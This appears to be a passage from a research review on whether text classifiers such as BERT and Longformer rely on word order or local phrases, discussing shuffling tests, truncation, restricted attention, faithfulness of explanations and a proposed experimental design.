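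Du and Ma ran the same test on T5's input vectors, which contain no context. The average of these vectors doesn't depend on word order, so the original and shuffled texts should have had a similarity of 1, but it was about 0.90 at every chunk size. Something besides order must have changed, perhaps which words fitted within a length limit. Much of the apparent effect of shuffling eight-word chunks may therefore not come from word order. The further fall of about 0.17, which comes from breaking up order within the chunks, is more informative.

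However, these similarities don't predict accuracy well. RoBERTa's average vector changed less than BERT's, but RoBERTa lost more accuracy on most GLUE tasks when Hessel and Schofield fine-tuned both models on shuffled text. Du and Ma caution that their result depends on how one combines the vectors.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports a related pattern in generative models. It measured how strongly a model's internal vectors for an answer vary together with those for the preceding text. Fully shuffling that text reduced the rise in this coupling across the later layers by 0.228 (interval 0.111 to 0.322), while shuffling it in four-token chunks reduced the rise by 0.120 (interval 0.051 to 0.173). Keeping four-token groups together avoided about half of the loss, although the intervals overlap.

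If BERT restored the original sentence as it processed a shuffled one, its vectors for the two versions should become more alike from layer to layer. Hessel and Schofield found that they became less alike, and Alleman and colleagues found the same for swaps of neighbouring words. This counts against the idea that pretrained BERT routinely unscrambles its input. It doesn't rule out unscrambling in fine-tuned classifiers, which may need to recover only the part of the meaning that decides the label. Both studies also averaged over many sentences, including some whose order no model could have recovered.

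None of these measurements shows whether keywords or word matching keeps predictions stable, since both use words that remain recognisable after shuffling. A more direct test would switch off RoBERTa's matching heads on shuffled questions and, as a control, random heads from the same layers. If matching keeps the answers stable, switching off the matching heads should change many more answers than switching off the random ones.

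## Limiting how much text the classifier can see

Shuffled text is unfamiliar to a normally trained classifier, and the classifier can still connect any word in it with any other. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping the text in order and limiting how much of it the classifier can read or combine. If a restricted classifier does as well as an unrestricted one, the task doesn't need what the restriction removed. That may include combinations of distant words, which remain available to the classifier when text is shuffled.

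### Adding up evidence from small patches

The strictest version of this idea comes from image recognition. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a classifier that can't relate distant parts of a picture. It computes a vector of 2,048 numbers for each small square patch of the image and turns that vector into a score for every class. It then averages the scores over all the patches:

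score(class c) = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(patch p)

Here N is the number of patches, f(patch p) is the vector for patch p, and w_c holds the weights for class c. A patch's position in the image does not affect the result.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five that score highest. BagNet reached 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide and 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the image each. VGG-16, an ordinary image network, scored 90.1% on normal images. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

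Like a model fine-tuned on shuffled text, BagNet shows what is enough for the task and leaves open what ordinary networks do. Brendel and Bethge therefore also masked parts of images given to ordinary networks. In BagNet, masking several well-separated parts at once lowers a class score by exactly the sum of the separate drops:

s(x) − s(x with all parts masked) = Σ_i [s(x) − s(x with part i masked)]

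VGG-16 came close to this pattern for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper, more accurate networks followed it less closely, so they did combine distant parts.

The same test would work on text, and it could distinguish two cases that LIME scores can't. If a classifier adds up independent evidence from "senator" and "traitor", masking both words lowers its score by the sum of the two separate drops. If it responds only to the combination, masking either word removes the entire effect, and masking the other as well changes nothing.

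A text version of BagNet would score every run of n consecutive words separately and average the scores. It could recognise "not dull" as praise, but a rebuttal at the end of an article couldn't change how it scored an extremist's words quoted at the beginning. The rebuttal could only add evidence of its own. (A threshold on the total can still require two words to appear together, so averaging doesn't exclude every kind of combination.)

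*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) describes a method called Aug-GAM. It passes each short word sequence through a pretrained language model separately, so the language model can't carry information from one sequence to another. It then sums the resulting vectors and fits a linear classifier to the sum.

Simpler models built on short pieces of text predate BERT. In *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Johnson and Zhang (2014) trained networks to learn vectors for small regions of text, and one variant ignored word order within each region. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) added short word sequences to a bag of words and performed about as well as methods that used order explicitly. Those methods were weaker than BERT, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much BERT gains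 from longer context. The word-sequence classifier that came close to BERT in the hyperpartisan news competition provides better evidence.

### Hyperpartisan news at full length

A less drastic restriction is to give the classifier only part of the document. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) introduced Longformer, a transformer that accepts 4,096 word pieces, eight times BERT's limit, and tested it on the same 645 hyperpartisan articles that Drissi and colleagues used. Longformer reached an F1 score of 94.8, compared with 87.4 for RoBERTa. This seems to conflict with Drissi and colleagues' 2019 finding that accuracy was high whichever proportion of an article BERT read.

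The gap is less impressive when counted in articles. Beltagy and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so the scores are based on only 64 or 65 articles. They averaged five runs, which reduces the variation from training but not from having so few articles. They also describe the RoBERTa baseline, in general, as processing long texts in separate segments and joining the results. If they did this for news too, both models received the whole article, and the gap reflects a difference in how the models combined its parts.

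*Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (Park, Vyas and Shah, 2022) compared BERT, which read only the first 512 word pieces of each article, with Longformer, which can read longer inputs. BERT classified 92.0% of 65 test articles correctly, and Longformer 95.7%. The difference is two or three articles, and the 95% interval for BERT's score runs from about 83% to 96%.

*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap, 92.9% against 97.9%, but it uses Beltagy and colleagues' split of the articles, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Its Longformer models also scored only 83% to 88% on the 64 validation articles, which suggests that the choice of articles matters more than the choice of model. Dai and colleagues advise against drawing practical conclusions from this dataset, partly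 because their results changed with the graphics card used.

All these test scores are far above the competition winner's 82.2%, which was measured on articles from unfamiliar publishers. A longer input may give a classifier more chances to recognise a familiar publisher's house style.

### When more text helps

Results on larger datasets are clearer, but they differ by task. Park and colleagues compared truncated BERT with several methods that read more of the text. The first two rows of the table show accuracy, and the others show F1 scores. EURLEX consists of European Union laws with 4,271 possible subject labels, and the book summaries have 227 possible genres.

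| Dataset | Test texts | BERT, first 512 pieces | BERT, plus random sentences | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 65 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 95.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| EURLEX | 6,000 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 54.5 |
| EURLEX, sections reversed | 6,000 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 56.5 |
| Book summaries | 1,279 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 56.5 |
| Book summaries, in pairs | 639 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 57.8 |

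Longformer probably performed so badly on EURLEX because it was poorly trained. Park and colleagues couldn't get good results from it at normal learning rates and used one a hundred times higher, but Dai and colleagues trained it successfully at an ordinary rate on other datasets.

The two altered datasets are more informative. The most useful parts of a EURLEX document are its first two sections, so Park and colleagues reversed the section order to move them towards the end. Truncated BERT lost only 2.6 points. About half the documents fit within 512 word pieces and so weren't cut, but even on the longer ones it lost only 3.9 points. The other sections evidently contain much of the same information.

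When two book summaries are joined into one text, a classifier has to read the second summary to predict the second book's genres. Longformer scored 5.5 points higher than truncated BERT on this task. But adding random sentences from the text gave BERT about four fifths of that gain, even though BERT read them separately from the opening and only the final layer combined the two. So the classifier needed more text, but it could get most of that gain without relating one part to another.

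Dai and colleagues tried a different kind of excerpt, made up of 512 word pieces picked at random from the whole document. MIMIC-III contains hospital discharge summaries, which the classifier labels with diagnoses and procedures. ECtHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, labelled with the articles allegedly violated. The scores are F1 for these two datasets and accuracy for 20 Newsgroups.

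| Dataset | Test texts | Average length in pieces | First 512 | Random 512 | Longformer, up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 1,729 | 2,737 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 68.2 |
| ECtHR | 986 | 2,532 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 81.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 | 551 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 86.3 |

On the court cases, a classifier given a random fifth of the text did better than one given an unbroken opening, and nearly as well as one given the whole document. If Dai and colleagues drew the word pieces one at a time, as their description suggests, the sampling also broke up most neighbouring pairs. In that case, the result fits the gain from shuffling that Hessel and Schofield found on long medical transcripts. For these tasks, seeing text from across the document can matter more than keeping phrases intact. On the discharge summaries, however, the random sample did worse than the opening, and both did far worse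 than the full text.

Choosing excerpts more selectively can improve results. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) kept only the highest-ranked sentences of each document and preserved classification performance. *Efficient Zero-Shot Long Document Classification by Reducing Context Through Sentence Ranking* (2025) reported competitive accuracy with a similar method, which ranks sentences by words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. Processing five sentences took less than half as long as processing the full document. The classifier needed only a few intact sentences, but the ranking step had to scan the whole document to find them, so the system as a whole still used global information.

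Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. In *Efficient Context-Limited Telescope Bibliography Classification for the WASP-2025 Shared Task Using SciBERT* (2026), a BERT-style model for scientific text processed less than half of the available context but beat models that could process more. Its specialised pretraining may explain this result just as well as the position of the evidence does.

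### A window in every layer

Truncation removes words along with the connections between them. Restricted attention keeps all the words and limits which of them can interact directly. With a sliding window of w word pieces, the piece at place i attends only to places j with

|i − j| ≤ w/2

A window of w places limits how far information can travel in one layer, but it can travel further over several layers. In the second layer, each neighbour's vector already contains information from that neighbour's own window, so information can travel another w/2 places. After L layers, it can come from up to L·w/2 places away on each side. Longformer's standard window is 512 places and its smaller version has 12 layers, so it can reach 3,072 places in each direction.

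Longformer also gives the classification marker global attention, so the marker and every word piece attend to each other. Distant words can therefore influence each other through the marker, no matter how narrow the attention window is.

Dai and colleagues varied the attention window and the input length separately on the validation set of MIMIC-III. Cutting the input from 4,096 word pieces to 512 lowered the F1 score from 64.0 to 52.2. In a second experiment, with extra pretraining on the hospital texts, narrowing the window from 512 to 32 lowered it only from 68.5 to 67.9. Narrowing the window also lowered scores by only about one point on the court cases and newsgroup posts. These classifiers need long inputs but apparently have little need for direct links between distant words. That makes sense for discharge summaries, where a separate passage may point to each diagnosis.

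Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, went further and removed every way for information to travel between distant parts of the text. Their starting model divided the text into blocks, let each block attend to parts of its neighbours, and gave the classification marker global attention. They pretrained and fine-tuned one variant without the overlap between blocks and another without the overlap or the global attention. In the second variant, information cannot pass between blocks in any layer, so a classifier that decides from the marker can use only the first 256 tokens of the input.

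| Model | Hyperpartisan accuracy | TriviaQA exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap and global attention | 95.0% | 68.1% |
| Global attention only | 96.5% | 68.4% |
| Neither | 94.6% | 56.5% |

On hyperpartisan news, removing both routes lowered the score by 0.4 points. If the validation set had the usual 64 articles, that is well below one article, and the other difference, between 96.5% and 94.6%, is little more than one. So the opening of an article seems to be enough to classify it, which agrees with Drissi and colleagues' evidence from short inputs. This doesn't show that short phrases are enough, because the model could still combine words freely within its 256 positions.

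In TriviaQA, the model answers a question about a long document, and the same change lowered the score by 12 points. Without global attention, information from the question stays within its own block. Beltagy and colleagues found a similar effect on WikiHop, where the model chooses an answer after reading several documents. Removing global attention lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 65.5%.

Restricting attention and shuffling words can give opposite results when a task depends on matching words between a question and a passage. A classifier can still match the words after a shuffle, but not when the attention limits leave no path for information to pass between the question and the passage.

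### Local and global layers in newer encoders

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) presents ModernBERT as a replacement for BERT. The model accepts up to 8,192 word pieces. Every third layer uses global attention, and the others use a 128-piece window. In preliminary experiments, Warner and colleagues found the same downstream performance with this arrangement as with global attention in every layer, even after training on 100 billion word pieces.

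That makes only two thirds of the global layers dispensable. The larger ModernBERT still has 10 global layers out of 28. Its good GLUE scores (97.1% on SST-2 and 90.8% on MNLI) aren't evidence that local attention suffices either, because GLUE texts are short. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of a classifier built on ModernBERT, likewise notes that its inputs averaged 101 word pieces, so even the local layers covered most of the text.

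*TextNCA* (2026) more directly compares a small model built from local attention with a six-layer transformer that uses global attention throughout. The two scored about the same on classification. The local model reached 93.46% on AG News, which sorts news by topic, and the global one 93.47%. The scores were 87.6% and 87.1% on SST-2, and 90.8% and 90.4% on the longer IMDb film reviews. The local model fell behind on question answering, and adding one global layer at the end didn't help. However, the local model applies its attention repeatedly and at several scales, so information can still spread through the text. Its similar classification scores therefore don't mean that it processed each phrase in isolation.

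### Available, useful and used

These experiments measure whether text is available, useful, or used. Text is available to a classifier if it lies within the input limit and the network has a path from it to the output. Text is useful for a task if a model can classify better with it than without it. A particular classifier uses the text if changing the text changes the classifier's answers. Truncation studies mostly measure usefulness, because they train a separate model for each length.

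*Fractional neural attention for efficient multiscale sequence processing* (2025) comes closer to measuring how much classifiers use long-range attention. It removed attention links longer than a set distance from small IMDb classifiers, then restored them step by step. A simplified form of standard attention kept substantial accuracy with only short links and improved modestly as longer ones returned. Two other designs, one of them a local attention model, fell to near chance when only the shortest links remained. All the models classified the same reviews, so a classifier's dependence on longer links comes partly from its design.

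A classifier can also fail to use informative text that is in its input. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested Laya, a public classifier built on the larger ModernBERT that answers questions about a text by choosing among options. The test placed a short informative text inside a longer document of irrelevant filler. Laya scored 60.5% when the informative text came first and 38.4% when 100 word pieces of boilerplate preceded it. Extending the input limit from 512 to 2,048 word pieces didn't fix this. The informative text was still in the input with its words in order, and ModernBERT's global layers could connect it to the output.

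The filler may have interfered with Laya's classification as well as displacing the text. The result still makes test-time shuffling harder to interpret, because shuffling chunks also moves phrases to new positions. Moving the decisive passage away from the opening could lower the accuracy of a classifier like Laya even if every phrase stayed intact and the order of the passages carried no information.

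## What a shuffling test can and cannot explain

Suppose that shuffling texts in chunks of four words hardly lowers a classifier's accuracy. Drissi and colleagues inferred from a result like this that their model relied mainly on local context. This inference holds only if chunk shuffling removes the global evidence and the classifier uses what remains as word groups rather than as single words. The classifier must also treat shuffled text much as it treats normal text, and on normal text it must not use any information that it could do without.

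### Four invented classifiers

Four hypothetical classifiers for 100-word texts each follow a single rule. The keyword classifier labels a review negative if it contains "dull". The pair classifier labels it negative if "not" comes directly before "good". The co-occurrence classifier flags an article if "senator" and "traitor" both appear, however far apart. The name-order classifier labels a text by which of two names comes first, with one name near the start and the other near the end.

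Each rule is always right on normal text, and each class contains half the texts. Reviews contain both "not" and "good" only if they contain the phrase "not good". The table gives each classifier's expected accuracy after shuffling.

| Classifier | Evidence it uses | Full shuffle | Chunks of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | one word | 100% | 100% |
| Pair | two adjacent words | 50.5% | 88% |
| Co-occurrence | two distant words, in any order | 100% | 100% |
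| Name order | the order of two distant words | 50% | 50% |

The 88% comes from where the cuts fall. "Not good" falls inside a chunk three quarters of the time. When a cut separates the two words, their chunks still end up side by side in the right order in 1 of every 25 shuffles, so the phrase survives 76% of the time overall. Reviews without the phrase are always classified correctly.

Three of the four classifiers do well on chunk-shuffled text, but only the pair classifier relies on a local word group. Adding a full shuffle distinguishes it from the other two. Neither shuffle can distinguish the keyword classifier, which needs a single word, from the co-occurrence classifier, which combines evidence from both ends of the text. Cutting each text in half would distinguish them, because the keyword classifier would still react to the half containing "dull", while the co-occurrence classifier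 would flag neither half.

A real classifier presumably mixes such rules. If a share p of texts depends on an adjacent pair, a share r depends on long-range order, and the rest depend on words in any order, the losses in percentage points are

loss(full shuffle) = 49.5p + 50r

loss(chunks of 4) = 12p + 50r

and so p = (loss(full shuffle) − loss(chunks of 4)) / 37.5. A classifier that loses 15 points under a full shuffle and 7.5 under chunks of four would depend on pairs for a fifth of its texts and on long-range order for about a tenth. The evidence for word groups is the improvement from one shuffle to the other. A high score on chunk-shuffled text alone is no evidence for them.

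### Strange input or missing evidence

The calculation assumes that shuffling only removes order. But a classifier may also do badly on shuffled text because it is unlike the text it was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so the missing pixels explain at most 13 points of the 76-point drop. Similarly, training RoBERTa on shuffled pairs recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on MNLI.

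The objection weakens conclusions drawn from large drops in accuracy more than those drawn from small ones. If accuracy barely falls, the strangeness of the shuffled text can't have hurt the classifier much. A small drop could still be misleading if the classifier switches to a cruder method when a sentence makes no sense. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn of something similar in large language models, which may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed. A useful control is to replace the words with random ones of similar frequency, as *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* did. If the classifier still gives the same label, that label is probably its default answer.

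Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of Hooker and colleagues' argument. They say that for one trained model, the cause of a changed prediction is known, because the researcher changed the input. In their view, asking what would have happened if the damaged input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

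Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. They imagine a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. If a researcher masks the word, the model has to classify a lone mask token, which its training data never taught it to do. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, but an explanation based on this output would not.

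This suggests checking a shuffling result by fine-tuning several copies of the classifier from different random seeds, which takes little compute. The copies should be about equally accurate on normal text. If shuffling lowers their accuracy by widely different amounts, much of the measured "reliance on order" is due to chance in training.

### What retraining measures

Training on shuffled text removes most of the strangeness but produces a different classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, and their demonstration on artificial data illustrates the difficulty well. Each example had 16 features, four of which carried information about the label:

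x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive, and only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features are informative. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features from a fitted linear model, accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model after removing features, accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove informative ones. They take this as a success for retraining, since the 12 features carry no information about the label.

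But the equation allows another reading. All 16 features share the noise η, so a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model did this, while the retrained model could cancel the noise with the informative features alone. So both tests were correct, the first about what the original model used and the second about what the task required. Word order could likewise help a text classifier that learned with it, even if a classifier that learned without it doesn't need it.

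Retrained scores also depend heavily on redundancy in the data. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a dataset of birds and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern depends on how a model works, so the gap comes from the pictures, where a missing pixel can usually be inferred from its neighbours. A difference between retrained scores at two chunk sizes may likewise reflect the texts more than any classifier.

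A compromise is to train one model on both intact and damaged text. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with most of its words removed, keeping the original label. This lowered normal accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked words in half of each training batch. They then used the network's internal vectors to test statistically whether the masked test texts resembled its training inputs. Such a test can detect texts that differ from the training inputs, but it can't prove that a text resembles them.

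Mixed training suits masking better than shuffling. Giving a shuffled copy the original label teaches the model that word order is irrelevant, which is the behaviour being tested. It also mislabels shuffled copies of texts whose label depends on word order. Mixed training is worth adding as an extra condition, but it can't replace testing an ordinary classifier.

### Evidence a classifier can manage without

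The same difference between what a model could do and what it does came up in research on tasks with two texts. A model that reads only the second sentence of an SNLI pair can often guess whether it follows from the first, because the people who wrote the sentences left clues in their wording. Many researchers concluded that models given both sentences must be relying on those clues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the first sentence when they could. A RoBERTa model given only the second sentence was 70% accurate, and one given both was 91% accurate. The researchers took 300 examples that simple models could solve and rewrote the first sentence by hand to change the correct label, so the verbal clues in the second sentence now pointed to the wrong answer. The RoBERTa model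 given both sentences still labelled about 73% of the rewritten pairs correctly, so it had not been relying on the clues alone.

The results were 90% for pairs changed from contradiction to entailment but 42% for those changed from neutral to entailment. A bag-of-words model scored only 16%, but that comparison is partly circular. Srikanth and Rudinger had chosen some examples because this model got the originals right, and a model that repeats its answer after the label changes will be wrong.

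Good scores after training on shuffled text show only that a classifier can do the task well without word order. A classifier trained on normal text might still use word order and rely on the words alone when the order is missing.

The best reply is to keep the text readable and make the two kinds of evidence conflict. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this idea for pairs of texts by replacing one text with the corresponding text from a random other example. The two texts are then almost always unrelated, so a model that uses both should change its answer. Across ten datasets, models' reliance on one text alone depended mostly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less attentive to both texts when its prompt included more worked examples, even though its accuracy rose.

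### Rare examples and stable labels

Suppose word order decides the label in 4% of test examples, and shuffling leaves the classifier right on only half of those. Accuracy falls by two points, which is too little to detect on a few hundred texts.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found this kind of minority in BERT. They trained a small network to tell from BERT's vectors whether a noun was a subject or an object, then swapped the two nouns in real sentences, producing sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". With vectors from the later layers, the network usually identified the roles correctly in both the original and swapped sentences. When they scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, its accuracy fell to near chance for nouns in unusual roles but remained high for those in usual roles. Usual roles are far more common, so the failure would be hard to see in an average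 over all nouns.

Average accuracy is arguably what most users need, and it is a reasonable standard for someone sorting film reviews that resemble the test set. It is less reassuring for a journalist whose article quotes an extremist to rebut him, because a classifier could mistake the article for extremist content.

An unchanged label can also conceal a large change in the classifier's reasons for it. With two labels, confidence depends on the difference s between their scores:

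confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the words contribute 3 to this difference and their order contributes another 3, the classifier is 99.75% confident. Removing the order halves the difference to 3, which lowers the confidence to 95.3% but doesn't change the label.

Gupta and colleagues measured RoBERTa's average confidence as 99.75% on normal SST-2 sentences and 99.1% across all their alterations of those sentences, of which shuffling was only one. This difference corresponds to a fall in s from about 6.0 to 4.7, or about a fifth, though converting an average this way is only approximate. The change is harmless to a user who needs only the label, but researchers studying what the classifier relies on should report the change in s for each example as well as the share of labels that stayed the same.

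### Whether the explanation is faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The explanation that a classifier reacts to telling phrases is highly plausible because such phrases are easy to spot in a review, but its plausibility has no bearing on whether it is faithful.

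Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to judge faithfulness, because an explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. This is a good reason to measure agreement rather than accuracy. If shuffling 100 texts corrects eight mistakes and causes eight new ones, accuracy stays the same even though the classifier has changed its answer on 16 texts.

They also identify assumptions behind common tests of faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Anyone who uses a retrained classifier's good score to explain an ordinary classifier needs something like this assumption. It is doubtful, since Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa models with nearly equal accuracy but very different sensitivity to shuffling. Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning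 is similar. Test-time shuffling depends on this when researchers treat an unchanged label as evidence that the model reasoned the same way.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that these assumptions fail for large language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt or change an answer because of a missing comma. A BERT classifier with fixed weights is more predictable, but separate training runs still vary.

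*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. An explanation must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance. The model must also have been trained on inputs changed in that way, or explicitly prepared for them. Shuffling the input of an ordinary classifier fails the second requirement. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out most experiments on already trained classifiers, which seems too harsh. But it is a reason to prefer test examples in normal, grammatical language.

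Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that varies by task and input, which is more practical here than a yes-or-no judgement. "It relies on short phrases" may describe a classifier's behaviour well enough on most film reviews, but poorly on reviews where the writer changes their mind near the end.

### A better test

A better experiment would use two shuffles. A between-chunk shuffle moves whole chunks and keeps the word order inside them. A within-chunk shuffle keeps the chunks in place and reorders the words inside each one. With chunks of four words, the within-chunk shuffle would reduce the pair classifier's accuracy to about 60% and leave the other three invented classifiers at 100%. The between-chunk shuffle would reduce the name-order classifier's accuracy to 50%.

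Shuffling the order of chunks also breaks phrases at the cuts, so the cuts should fall between sentences or clauses where possible. Researchers should also report whether they shuffled words or word pieces, because keeping the pieces of a word together gives the model some information about word order during training.

The researcher would fine-tune classifiers on normal text and on text shuffled within chunks, between chunks or fully, using at least five random seeds for each condition. That makes at least 20 training runs, which is feasible for a model of BERT's size. Training settings need to be tuned separately for each condition. The researcher would then test the normally trained classifiers on every kind of text, with many shuffles of each example, and the retrained ones on the kind they were trained on. Hase and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling both test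 examples and training runs, which accounts for random variation in both.

Researchers should report the results alongside a majority baseline and a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same examples. If the bag-of-words classifier matches the neural classifier's score on chunk-shuffled text, that score is no evidence that the neural classifier relies on word groups. Researchers should also compare each example's predicted label and score difference s before and after shuffling, and count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

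The most informative part would be a set of hand-made pairs in which the same words, in two readable orders, require different labels. A near pair could be "The film is gripping, not dull" and "The film is dull, not gripping". A far pair could start with a review that has "I loved it" early on, "Then I watched it again" in the middle and "I hated it" at the end, with a paragraph of plot in each gap. Swapping the first and last of those sentences reverses the final verdict. Srikanth and Rudinger had one person write their examples and another label them without seeing the intended answers, and the same precaution would be useful here.

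A pair should count only if the classifier gets both versions right. A pure bag-of-words classifier gives both versions the same label, so it scores zero. On far pairs, a classifier that adds up evidence from separate sentences also scores zero, because the two versions contain identical sentences. Random guessing between two labels would get a quarter of the pairs right.

| Result | What it would mean |
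|---|---|
| Neither shuffle changes many answers or scores, and the classifier fails both near and far pairs | It uses single words or order-free combinations, which cutting the texts in half could help to separate |
| Only the within-chunk shuffle does harm, and the classifier passes near pairs but fails far ones | It relies on local word groups |
| Only the between-chunk shuffle does harm, and the classifier passes far pairs | It uses long-range order |
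| Only the between-chunk shuffle does harm, and the classifier fails far pairs | It may depend on where in the text the decisive passage stands |
| Shuffling does harm at test time but hardly any after retraining | The task can be done without the order; whether the normal classifier uses it depends on the pairs |
| Shuffling still does harm after retraining, across seeds and after separate tuning | The order helps this kind of model with the task |
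| Shuffling does little harm, but the classifier passes near and far pairs | It can use order, but few examples in the test set require it |

A classifier can fail on far pairs for more than one reason. It may be unable to connect distant sentences, or its training data may not have included reviews whose verdict changes. Fine-tuning a copy on a few hundred separate far pairs would help distinguish these causes. If the copy then passes new pairs with different wording, the network was capable of using long-range order all along, but the original training data did little to encourage it.
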